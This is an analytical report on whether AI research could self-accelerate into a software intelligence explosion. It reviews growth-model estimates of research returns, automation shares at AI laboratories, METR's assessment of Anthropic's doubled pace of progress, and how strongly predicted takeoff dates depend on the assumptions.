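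They estimated two versions of this relationship. The basic version counts all computing power used for research. The other counts "frontier experiments", which are a given fraction of the size of the largest training runs. They reason that a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

The choice matters because it determines whether the input got cheaper or more expensive relative to researchers. If wages stay the same, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and the largest training run becomes a thousand times as big, computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers but a frontier experiment becomes 100 times as expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If the input is computing power, which got cheaper, this suggests that it easily replaces researchers. If the input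 is frontier experiments, which got more expensive, laboratories must have had no good replacement for them.

The table gives the estimates of θ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | All computing power | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different price of computing | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

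In the first column of results, the main estimate is far above 1, so software could accelerate alone if r exceeded 1. In the second, θ is close to zero, so more AI researchers would contribute almost nothing without more experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative θ, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. This is true for frontier experiments, but in the basic version, calculating one price differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89 (last row), which is below the threshold and changes the conclusion.

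The data are also very thin. There are only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, and 11 of them come from DeepMind. The staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The simulated standard errors for the two main estimates, 0.66 and 0.42, are larger than those in the table.

The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, which is a particular problem because that version tries to estimate from the same data how well researchers can replace experiments.

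The basic version also has a problem, because if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. Neither result is a sound basis for a forecast, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the conflict between them as an open empirical question that the whole debate depends on.

Forethought uses history to argue against the pessimistic version. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible frontier experiments fell. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. Developers have also learned to predict properties of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This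 evidence makes a θ of zero hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out a θ of 0.7, which would also stop the acceleration early.

### Two kinds of progress, and the slower one decides

Tadepalli leaves out experiments and considers the period when people still do part of the research. AI can then improve in two ways. It can become able to do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability, or it can get better at tasks it can already do or do more of them per unit of computing power, which he calls efficiency.

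The table below applies his formula to a laboratory with 100 human researchers and θ = 0.5 between research tasks. It shows total research effort, measured in human researchers (own arithmetic).

| | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips run the equivalent of 100 researchers | 200 | 200 |
| Chips run the equivalent of 10,000 researchers | 396 | 10,100 |

Making AI a hundred times as efficient barely doubles research effort if people still have to do half the tasks. If AI could do nearly every task but were no more efficient, research effort would not increase, because the laboratory would still have only 200 workers, human and artificial, however it divided the tasks among them. Research effort becomes 50 times as large only when AI is both a hundred times as efficient and able to do nearly every task.

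The explosion condition follows from these two limits. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology lets the same chips do e per cent more work and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by c per cent. The AI workforce then grows by e per cent. The ceiling that human tasks place on research rises by c/(1−θ) per cent, by the formula for human tasks in the previous section. In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates, while the next improvement becomes β per cent harder to find. Allowing for duplicated effort, growth accelerates only if both of these conditions hold:

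efficiency returns = λe/β > 1

capability returns = λc / [(1−θ)β] > 1

If only the efficiency condition holds, the number of AI researchers keeps growing, but the tasks that people still have to do hold up research. If only the capability condition holds, the laboratory spreads its workforce over more and more tasks, and research slows down because the workforce grows too slowly. Growth slows down for the same reason in a semi-endogenous economy without population growth.

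In this model, AI never becomes able to do quite everything. If it did, the ceiling and the capability condition would both disappear, and the only requirement would be that r exceed 1. Tadepalli's capability condition is thus a second requirement for the period before full automation, when laboratories can already observe how fast AI is taking over tasks.

### From task lengths to a rate of automation

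The r of 1.07 reported earlier, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, measures efficiency returns. Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do.

Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He makes four assumptions to turn this trend into a rate of automation:

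- The time a person needs for a task measures how difficult it is for AI.
- AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task that is longer.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours people spend on it.
- Above a certain length, the hours follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work.

He estimates that fraction at about 60%, based on the lengths of METR's test tasks. If people still do 40% of the work, one doubling cuts their share to 16% and a second cuts it to about 6% (own arithmetic).

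Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software. With growth from software alone, the share of work left to people falls by about 69% a year. If θ is 0.61, the value in *GATE*, that fall raises the ceiling on research about 20-fold a year, or 4.3 doublings, while research staff doubled about 1.24 times a year (own arithmetic from his figures). Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives, apart from rounding, his capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

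The Pareto assumption rests on very little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks with measured times are longer than four hours, and none is longer than 18.5 hours, so applying the estimate to projects that take months is extrapolation. If he had fitted the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour instead of four, each doubling would automate about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns would fall to about 1.4 (own arithmetic).

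The link between length and difficulty is just as doubtful. METR's tasks have a clear goal and automatic scoring, and need little outside knowledge. Real research also involves short tasks that are hard for AI, such as deciding in a ten-minute conversation which of two projects to drop. If AI couldn't do these tasks, its time horizon could keep doubling even after the human share of the work stopped falling.

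### What the 49% means

Tadepalli tested how much these uncertainties matter by drawing 200,000 random combinations of his six inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions hold in 49% of the combinations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median capability return is 2.01, below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for θ and the distribution of task lengths extend further below their baseline values than above them.

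He stresses that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose and is not the probability of an acceleration. A central estimate of efficiency returns just above one makes a result near one half almost inevitable. The simulations are more informative about which condition matters. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerate, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

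This makes efficiency the better thing to measure and, in the model, to regulate. Reducing efficiency returns by about 6% from the baseline would prevent the acceleration, however fast AI learned new tasks. But the disagreement about the baseline is much larger than 6%.

The model also leaves out two of the three possible chip bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues list. It includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power needed for experiments or for training new systems. A shortage of computing power for experiments could therefore stop the acceleration even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. However, the model's simple treatment of ability could make its predictions too pessimistic. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

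### Why do the estimates lie so close to one?

The theory gives no reason to expect r to be close to one. Estimates for AI software are close to one because efficiency and research have both grown very fast. These estimates are also less independent than they seem. For example, Forethought and Tadepalli both use the same study of computer vision.

Reasonable changes to the inputs can move the result to either side of the threshold. One of the four efficiency estimates that Tadepalli combines is only about 9% a year, because it leaves out improvements whose benefit depends on model size. Dropping it raises efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26, and the share of draws in which the efficiency condition holds from 56% to about 70%. If experimental compute counts as a research input alongside staff, returns fall to 0.80 and the share falls to about 30% (own arithmetic, with the spread of the estimates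 unchanged).

If r were close to one, it would make little difference whether it was above or below. With λ = 1 and fully automated research, after software has improved a thousandfold, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast if r is 1.07 and about 0.6 times as fast if r is 0.93. Both would look much like steady exponential growth, and the initial jump in speed from automating research would matter far more than the later change. But r could be far from one. Tadepalli's range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. After the same thousandfold improvement, progress would be about 65 times as fast at the upper end of that range and several thousand times slower at the lower end (own arithmetic).

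## How close was AI research to the threshold in 2026?

Estimates of r for AI software are so close to one that the distance to the threshold also depends on how much current AI systems contribute to the research that improves them. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that this feedback had a little over half the strength needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. In November, an outside review of Anthropic found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be right, because feedback can make progress much faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

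### Adding up the feedback

Better software affects later software research along two paths. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps researchers find improvements. Each path has one or more steps, each with an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path, add the products and compare the sum with one.

Suppose λ and β are both ½. The direct path then has a strength of 1−β, or 0.5. For the second path, suppose 1% better software makes AI 2% more capable, 1% more capable AI adds 0.3% to research effort, and 1% more effort produces 0.5% more improvements. The strength of this path is the product of those three numbers, 0.3, so the two paths sum to 0.8 and progress slows down. If 1% more capable AI added 0.6% to research effort instead, the second path would have a strength of 0.6, the sum would be 1.1,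 and progress would accelerate.

The full model also includes economic paths, in which better AI brings in money to buy more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave these paths out of their calculation because they expect them to be slower. Including them would make the threshold easier to reach.

### Where the 15% comes from

They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past models trained with ten times as much compute scored about 15 points higher, so 1% more compute adds about 0.065 points (own calculation from their estimate). They assume that 1% better software adds the same amount.

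The calculation assumes r is one, because software efficiency, laboratory staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. With r at one, the feedback sustains itself if 1% better software leads to 1% more research effort. Since 1% better software adds only 0.065 points to a model's score, each point must raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the new model had made its research about 15% more productive.

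All the uncertainty about r carries over to this number. The table shows the required gain for some of the estimates reported earlier (my own calculations).

| Source of the estimate | r | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 19% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 14% |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 11% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 8% |

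The estimate that r is one may also be out of date, because it leaves out the AI systems now used in research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If these models accounted for 5% of research spending and their use kept growing that fast, r would be about 0.7 and the required gain about 21%, assuming software efficiency still only tripled each year (own arithmetic).

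### Where the 9% comes from

Nobody has measured how much one index point adds to research productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold (own arithmetic).

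The fourfold figure is self-reported, apparently the median answer from 130 research staff in a poll that gentic.news describes. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In May, METR (2026) recommended larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options for Anthropic's staff surveys. The calculation also combines figures for different models, since the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

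Even if the answers were accurate, they would describe only people's work, and research also needs computing power. If people's work accounts for a third of research input, making it four times as productive makes research only about 1.6 times as fast, or 3% per point (own arithmetic).

However, an average over 16 points may not show a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. According to METR, two of them describe the calibration in a note on the paper as a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

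### How much of the research does AI do?

The best-known statistic is that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures the automation share f, which weights each task by its importance to output.

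Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast (own arithmetic), because people would still have to choose the experiment, check the code and interpret the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company also found that its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*.

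Anthropic's newer measure comes closer to f. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work but is not fully autonomous in any area measured. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models for the ratings. Business Today notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that there is no standard method.

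OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). This is also a self-assessment, and it does not include the share of research AI does now.

A better measure would be the share of research spending that goes to AI. A company that wants the most research for its money adjusts its spending until an extra dollar would add the same amount of research whichever input it buys. The elasticity of research with respect to an input then equals that input's share of spending. If a laboratory spends $80 million on researchers and $20 million on running AI researchers, the elasticity of effective labour to AI (η) is 20%, whatever share of the code AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure, the capital share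 of spending on AI research.

The share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives a second way to check the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate which implies that one more index point is worth 15% to 30% more computing power for running AI researchers. Multiplying this by the spending share gives the gain per point. A gain of 9% would require a share between 29% and 58% (own arithmetic). A gain of 15% would require a share of at least half, and at the lower end of the estimate even 100% would not quite be enough. No laboratory has published its actual share. If it is much smaller than 29%, either the staff overestimated their productivity or the older estimate is too low for current models.

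### Why hasn't 26% been enough?

In the network model, 13% automation everywhere is enough for growth to explode. Anthropic's 26% is twice that but covers only one kind of research at one company. The table shows the sum of the feedbacks for different automation shares, using the model's central values and assuming the whole industry matches Anthropic (own arithmetic).

| Software research | Chip research | General research and production | Sum (threshold: 1) |
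|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0% | 0% | 0.26 |
| 26% | 5% | 5% | 0.59 |
| 26% | 15% | 0% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.23 |

If 26% is a fair estimate of f, it is not surprising that growth has not exploded. If the true share were close to the 90% in which AI at least collaborates, the lack of an explosion would be harder to explain, because a little automation elsewhere would be enough to cross the threshold. Even then, growth accelerates slowly just above the threshold, so a few months without an explosion would not contradict the model. None of the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover chip research, which has the largest weight in the model.

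### Anthropic's progress doubles

Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold, at which AI makes capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*). It gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff to check this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

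This is stronger evidence than a company's own statistics, but outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

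The 1.9 figure also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR itself cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*).

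Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings already meet Anthropic's threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra also calculates how much AI must speed up researchers' work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on software and training compute, so if compute grows at its old rate, software must improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's part in software progress, she uses two to three times. If experiments and people's work matter equally in research, speeding up software that much requires people to work about four to nine times as fast. Sustaining the new pace requires more help, because easy ideas run out sooner, so she estimates that the speedup needed today is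 about ten times.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These informal answers are as unreliable as the fourfold figure, but they allow another check on the 9%. A doubling implies a productivity gain of 15% per point if the new model scores five points higher than Mythos 5, and 9% per point if it scores eight points higher (own arithmetic).

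### Does a doubled pace mean that AI research has crossed the threshold?

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast progress is, whereas the explosion condition concerns whether faster progress leads to still faster progress. Suppose every 1% improvement in software leads, through more capable AI, to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If r is one, this feedback eventually doubles the growth rate of capabilities. Progress then stays at its new rate as long as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, and slows down if they stop (own arithmetic).

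The strength of the feedback is hard to infer from a single year because the feedback takes time to build up. Suppose it began in October 2025, that software had been tripling and training compute growing 4.5-fold each year, and that r is one. For capabilities to improve 1.9 times as fast on average over the following year, the strength would have to be about 0.85 if λ and β are both one, or about 1.3 if they are both ½ (own arithmetic). METR's result is therefore consistent with a strength either below or above the threshold of one, although both values are higher than the 0.56 implied by the 9% estimate.

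METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. But according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. Most of the speed-up so far has come from people using AI as an assistant. If that continues, people's time will eventually limit progress, as in the growth models where some tasks always need people.

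### Evidence from outside the laboratories

The best publicly released models have not shown a similar acceleration. Their score on Epoch AI's index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. This conflicts with METR's result less than it seems to, because laboratories do not release some of their best models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could look like one sudden jump in an otherwise steady trend, and that the case for acceleration depends on internal models.

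The choice of models matters for any such test. In its study of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI checks its result on four versions of the data. One version includes only models that set a record on release, and another includes only the main numbered releases from three companies.

Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of AI's research ability with mixed results. In Si and colleagues (2025), AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's. But *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Four attempts are too few to estimate an automation share, but they suggest that AI needed help with more than choosing what to study.

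In another trial, METR researchers paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Each 1% improvement by human contributors cost about $2,500. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that buying more AI research time still adds little once the easy improvements are gone. The agents' results come from a single run, and a better model might get further before stalling.

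### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI research accelerated by itself, the rest of the economy might change little at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which help produce other goods and services. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. An AI system could therefore become very good at speeding up training code without getting much better at running a hospital.

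For broad capabilities to accelerate too, software improvements must keep adding to them at nearly the same rate. Suppose the feedback paths in software research sum to 1.2, so software accelerates. If each 1% improvement in software reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities to software by 0.3%, the sum for broad capabilities is 0.9, and their growth slows (own arithmetic). This could happen if AI lacked data on practical work, while research on algorithms supplied its own data through tests a computer can score.

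Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics, programming and other work where answers are easy to check. The benchmarks behind METR's figure consist of such tasks, so the doubled pace may mostly reflect narrow progress. But narrow progress could lead to broader progress, because a system that was only good at improving algorithms might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help with practical work.

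### What companies could publish

Most of these disagreements concern numbers that AI companies already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues consider three of them the most important:

- how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, which requires the training compute of models released since 2024
- how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers
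- how much AI contributes to research directly, for example its share of technical advances

The first two would give a better estimate of r, and the second would also show how much weight AI has in research. Companies could also separate researchers from engineers in their staff figures. They could easily get an estimate of how well people can replace computing power by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

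The gain per index point is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which some researchers get more capable AI than others. Comparing models one point apart would be impractical, because reliably detecting a 15% difference would take about 175 teams in each group if the output of research teams typically varies by half the average. With models five points apart, a gain of 15% per point would double output, so about ten teams in each group would be enough (own arithmetic). A laboratory could run such a trial by giving only some of its teams early access to its next major model.

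## How much does the predicted date depend on the assumptions?

Once an economy or laboratory passes the threshold, two numbers determine when its equations reach infinity: how fast technology improves at the start, and how much each improvement raises that growth rate. Economists don't know either number well. For AI software, the assumptions that different researchers have defended give times ranging from a few weeks to never.

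### A formula for the date

Let g be the initial growth rate of technology, A, and let ε be the percentage by which the growth rate rises when A increases by 1%. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, ε equals p − 1, and growth accelerates when ε is above zero.

Write G for the growth rate at any later date. Technology then improves at rate G, and this makes the growth rate itself rise at rate εG, so dG/dt = εG². The solution is easiest to see from 1/G, which falls by exactly ε every year. It starts at 1/g and reaches zero, where growth is infinite, after

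t* = 1/(εg)

The earlier p = 2 economy starts with 2% growth and ε = 1, so its predicted takeoff is 1/0.02 = 50 years away. With the same initial growth but ε = 0.2, it would be 250 years away.

Forethought gives r > 1 as the condition for software progress to accelerate when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In that case, ε = λ − β = β(r − 1). The table gives the waiting time in years for β = 1 and g = 1.1 a year, the continuous rate at which software efficiency triples annually (own calculations). In the third column, the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. The last column gives the time until software is a thousand times as efficient.

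| r | Infinity, chips fixed | Infinity, chips growing | Thousandfold improvement, chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never | never | 9.0 |
| 1 | never | never | 6.3 |
| 1.05 | 18 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 1.1 | 9 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

When r falls from 1.05 to 1, the predicted date of infinity changes from 18 years to never, but the date of a thousandfold improvement changes by only a year. The second date is therefore more useful for anyone who wants to know when AI software will be far better than today's. It also describes something that could happen. Adding a minimum loop time rules out infinity altogether, but would change the date of a thousandfold improvement much less.

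Near the threshold, a growing supply of chips makes a large difference to the predicted date, because it speeds up research while the feedback is still weak. At r = 1.05, it cuts the predicted wait from 18 years to two and a half. A forecast that assumes a fixed number of chips is therefore of little use for a laboratory that can buy more.

### Why dates are least certain near the threshold

The wait is most sensitive to ε when ε is small, because ε is in the denominator. Raising r from 1.05 to 1.1 brings the date forward by nine years, while raising it from 1.75 to 1.8 brings the date forward by four weeks (own arithmetic). No existing estimate of r for software is accurate to 0.05.

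This also makes average dates useless. If r were equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, the median wait would be 1.8 years, but the average would be infinite because values just above 1 give such long waits (own arithmetic). If r could also be below 1, the takeoff might never happen, and an average date cannot include that possibility.

An error in measured software progress affects the predicted date twice, because economists use the same growth rate to estimate r and to calculate the date. Suppose β is 1 and laboratory staff grows at Tadepalli's figure. If software becomes twice as efficient each year, r is 0.81 and the equation never reaches infinity. If it becomes 2.5 times as efficient, r is 1.07 and the equation reaches infinity after about 16 years. If it becomes three times as efficient, r is 1.28 and this takes about three years, while at the proposed 60-fold rate it would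 take less than a month (own arithmetic). Nobody can currently measure efficiency well enough to tell a 2.5-fold improvement from a threefold one.

Even a perfect estimate of r would not fix the date, because λ and β also matter separately. Suppose r is 1.2, software efficiency has been tripling every year, and automation suddenly makes total research effort ten times as large (own calculations):

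| λ | β | Progress just after automation | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 16 times as fast | 3.4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 times as fast | 2.3 years |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | twice as fast | 9 years |

When both parameters are small, the initial jump is smaller and each later improvement raises the growth rate by less. The historical data used to estimate r provide very little evidence about which row is right.

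### Simulated dates for the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues simulate their network model with a one-time automation shock, in which AI's share of the tasks jumps to a new value and stays there. Software initially improves 110% a year and chips 37%. The second column of the table gives their results in years after the shock. (The main text of the paper swaps the dates for 15% and 20%, but the figure caption has them right.)

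| Work done by AI | Simulated date | Everything starts half as fast | Everything starts a fifth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 16 | 32 | 80 |
| 20% everywhere | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations. If every process in the model ran at half the speed, including building new machines, the economy would pass through the same stages in twice the time. At a fifth of the speed, software would initially improve 22% a year and chips about 7%, which is slow by recent standards but still far faster than productivity grows in the rest of the economy.

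Automating 20% of the work instead of 15% brings the predicted date forward by seven years, and automating all of it brings the date forward by only eight more. The date is again most sensitive close to the threshold, which is 13.3% for equal automation.

The high starting rates are somewhat doubtful. Software efficiency has tripled every year, but laboratories have also roughly tripled their research inputs every year, and this growth in inputs came from investors rather than from the feedback in the model. How fast software would improve without that growth depends on β, so the starting rate can't be estimated from the recent trend independently of β.

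The one-year date is the least believable of the four. With every task automated, the model's economy would have to build an unlimited number of machines and chips within twelve months, but a single chip factory takes years to build. The six-year date depends more on software, where such delays are shorter. However, Davidson and colleagues describe that estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calibration that leaves out bottlenecks from human tasks.

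### When automation arrives, and how suddenly

All these waiting times start when AI research is fully automated, so predicting a calendar date also requires predicting when that will happen. If r were 1.8, software on fixed chips would reach infinity about a year after full automation, and nearly all the uncertainty about the calendar date would be about when AI becomes able to do the research. If r were 1.05, the wait would be 18 years and would matter at least as much as when automation arrives.

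The pace of automation matters even more for the economy as a whole. In the earlier one-sector example, the economy reaches the threshold after about 50 years if machines take over 2% of the remaining human work each year. At 1% a year it takes about 100 years, and at 4% about 25 years (own arithmetic). None of these rates would look remarkable in the first few years.

Most simulations assume that automation arrives all at once, because that is easier to calculate. Suppose instead that AI's share of software research rises evenly from zero to 100% over five years, with λ = 1.2, β = 1, θ = 1, a fixed number of people and chips, and enough chips to run ten times as many AI researchers as there are people. With sudden full automation at the start, the model would reach infinity in 3.4 months, as in the first row of the table above. With gradual automation, it would do so after four and a half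 to five years, shortly before AI does all the research (own calculations).

The delay is expected, since most of the automation comes later. The difference in warning time is more useful to know. In the gradual case, software progress reaches twice its initial pace by about the third year, which leaves more than a year and a half to notice and respond. In the sudden case, only a few months separate normal progress from the end of the equation's useful range.

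### Time to retrain

An improvement to training methods helps AI researchers only after a laboratory has trained a new system with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much this delays an acceleration.

The note measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Forethought's best guess for this number, 1/ε, is five. Doubling the pace also requires halving the length of training runs, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings rather than five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If only one doubling were needed without retraining, including it would raise the number to two, and the acceleration would take twice as long.

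This assumes that training times shrink gradually as automation advances, and that a laboratory can always finish a run sooner by spreading it over more chips. If automation comes suddenly, while training runs still take months, the delay is much larger. Forethought calculates the delay with a simple spreadsheet in which software efficiency initially doubles about every month. The table shows how many months software efficiency takes to reach infinity.

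| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The initial doubling times in these three rows are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5 months. With these values, the formula t* = 1/(εg) matches the results for the cases without retraining to within a month (own arithmetic), so it works well when improvements take effect immediately.

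Some of the slowdown in the last two columns comes from how the spreadsheet divides computing power. With retraining, half goes to training and half to algorithm research, while without retraining all of it goes to algorithm research. The spreadsheet also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and cheaper ways to run a finished model. Forethought concludes that an acceleration is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or the improvements that need no retraining are large.

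### How far software could get in a year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ask how many years of AI progress could happen in one year through better software alone. That is more useful to a government or company making plans than a prediction of infinite growth. Their answer depends on how much full automation speeds up software research at first, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, which include gains from both software and computing power.

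Software alone would have to supply a large increase to match three or ten years of progress. If software efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, the two combined grow 2,500-fold in three years and 200-billion-fold in ten.

At r = 1.2 and β = 1, software could improve 2,500-fold within a year if automation immediately made progress 3.6 times as fast. An initial speed-up of 4.5 times would be enough for a 200-billion-fold improvement. At r = 1, the corresponding speed-ups would be 7 and 24 times (own arithmetic). So if r is clearly above one, a laboratory that makes three years of progress in a year will make ten years of progress almost as quickly, provided software can still improve that much. How much further software can improve then matters more than the initial speed-up. Nobody has a good measurement of that limit, and the two probabilities are informed guesses.

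### Dates from past growth

Another approach is to fit a curve to centuries of past growth and extend it, without modelling research or automation. The best-known example, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), is also a warning against relying on this method. It predicted that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster and his co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger. They supposed that a larger human population might instead grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate. They let the growth rate rise with a power of the population and chose the values that fitted the data best. The result was almost exactly the equation with ε = 1, in which each doubling takes half the time remaining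 before the predicted date.

The curve fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7%, and the estimated date had a standard error of 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their forecast extended the record by only 4% in time, as they pointed out, but it also extended the population from about three billion people to infinitely many.

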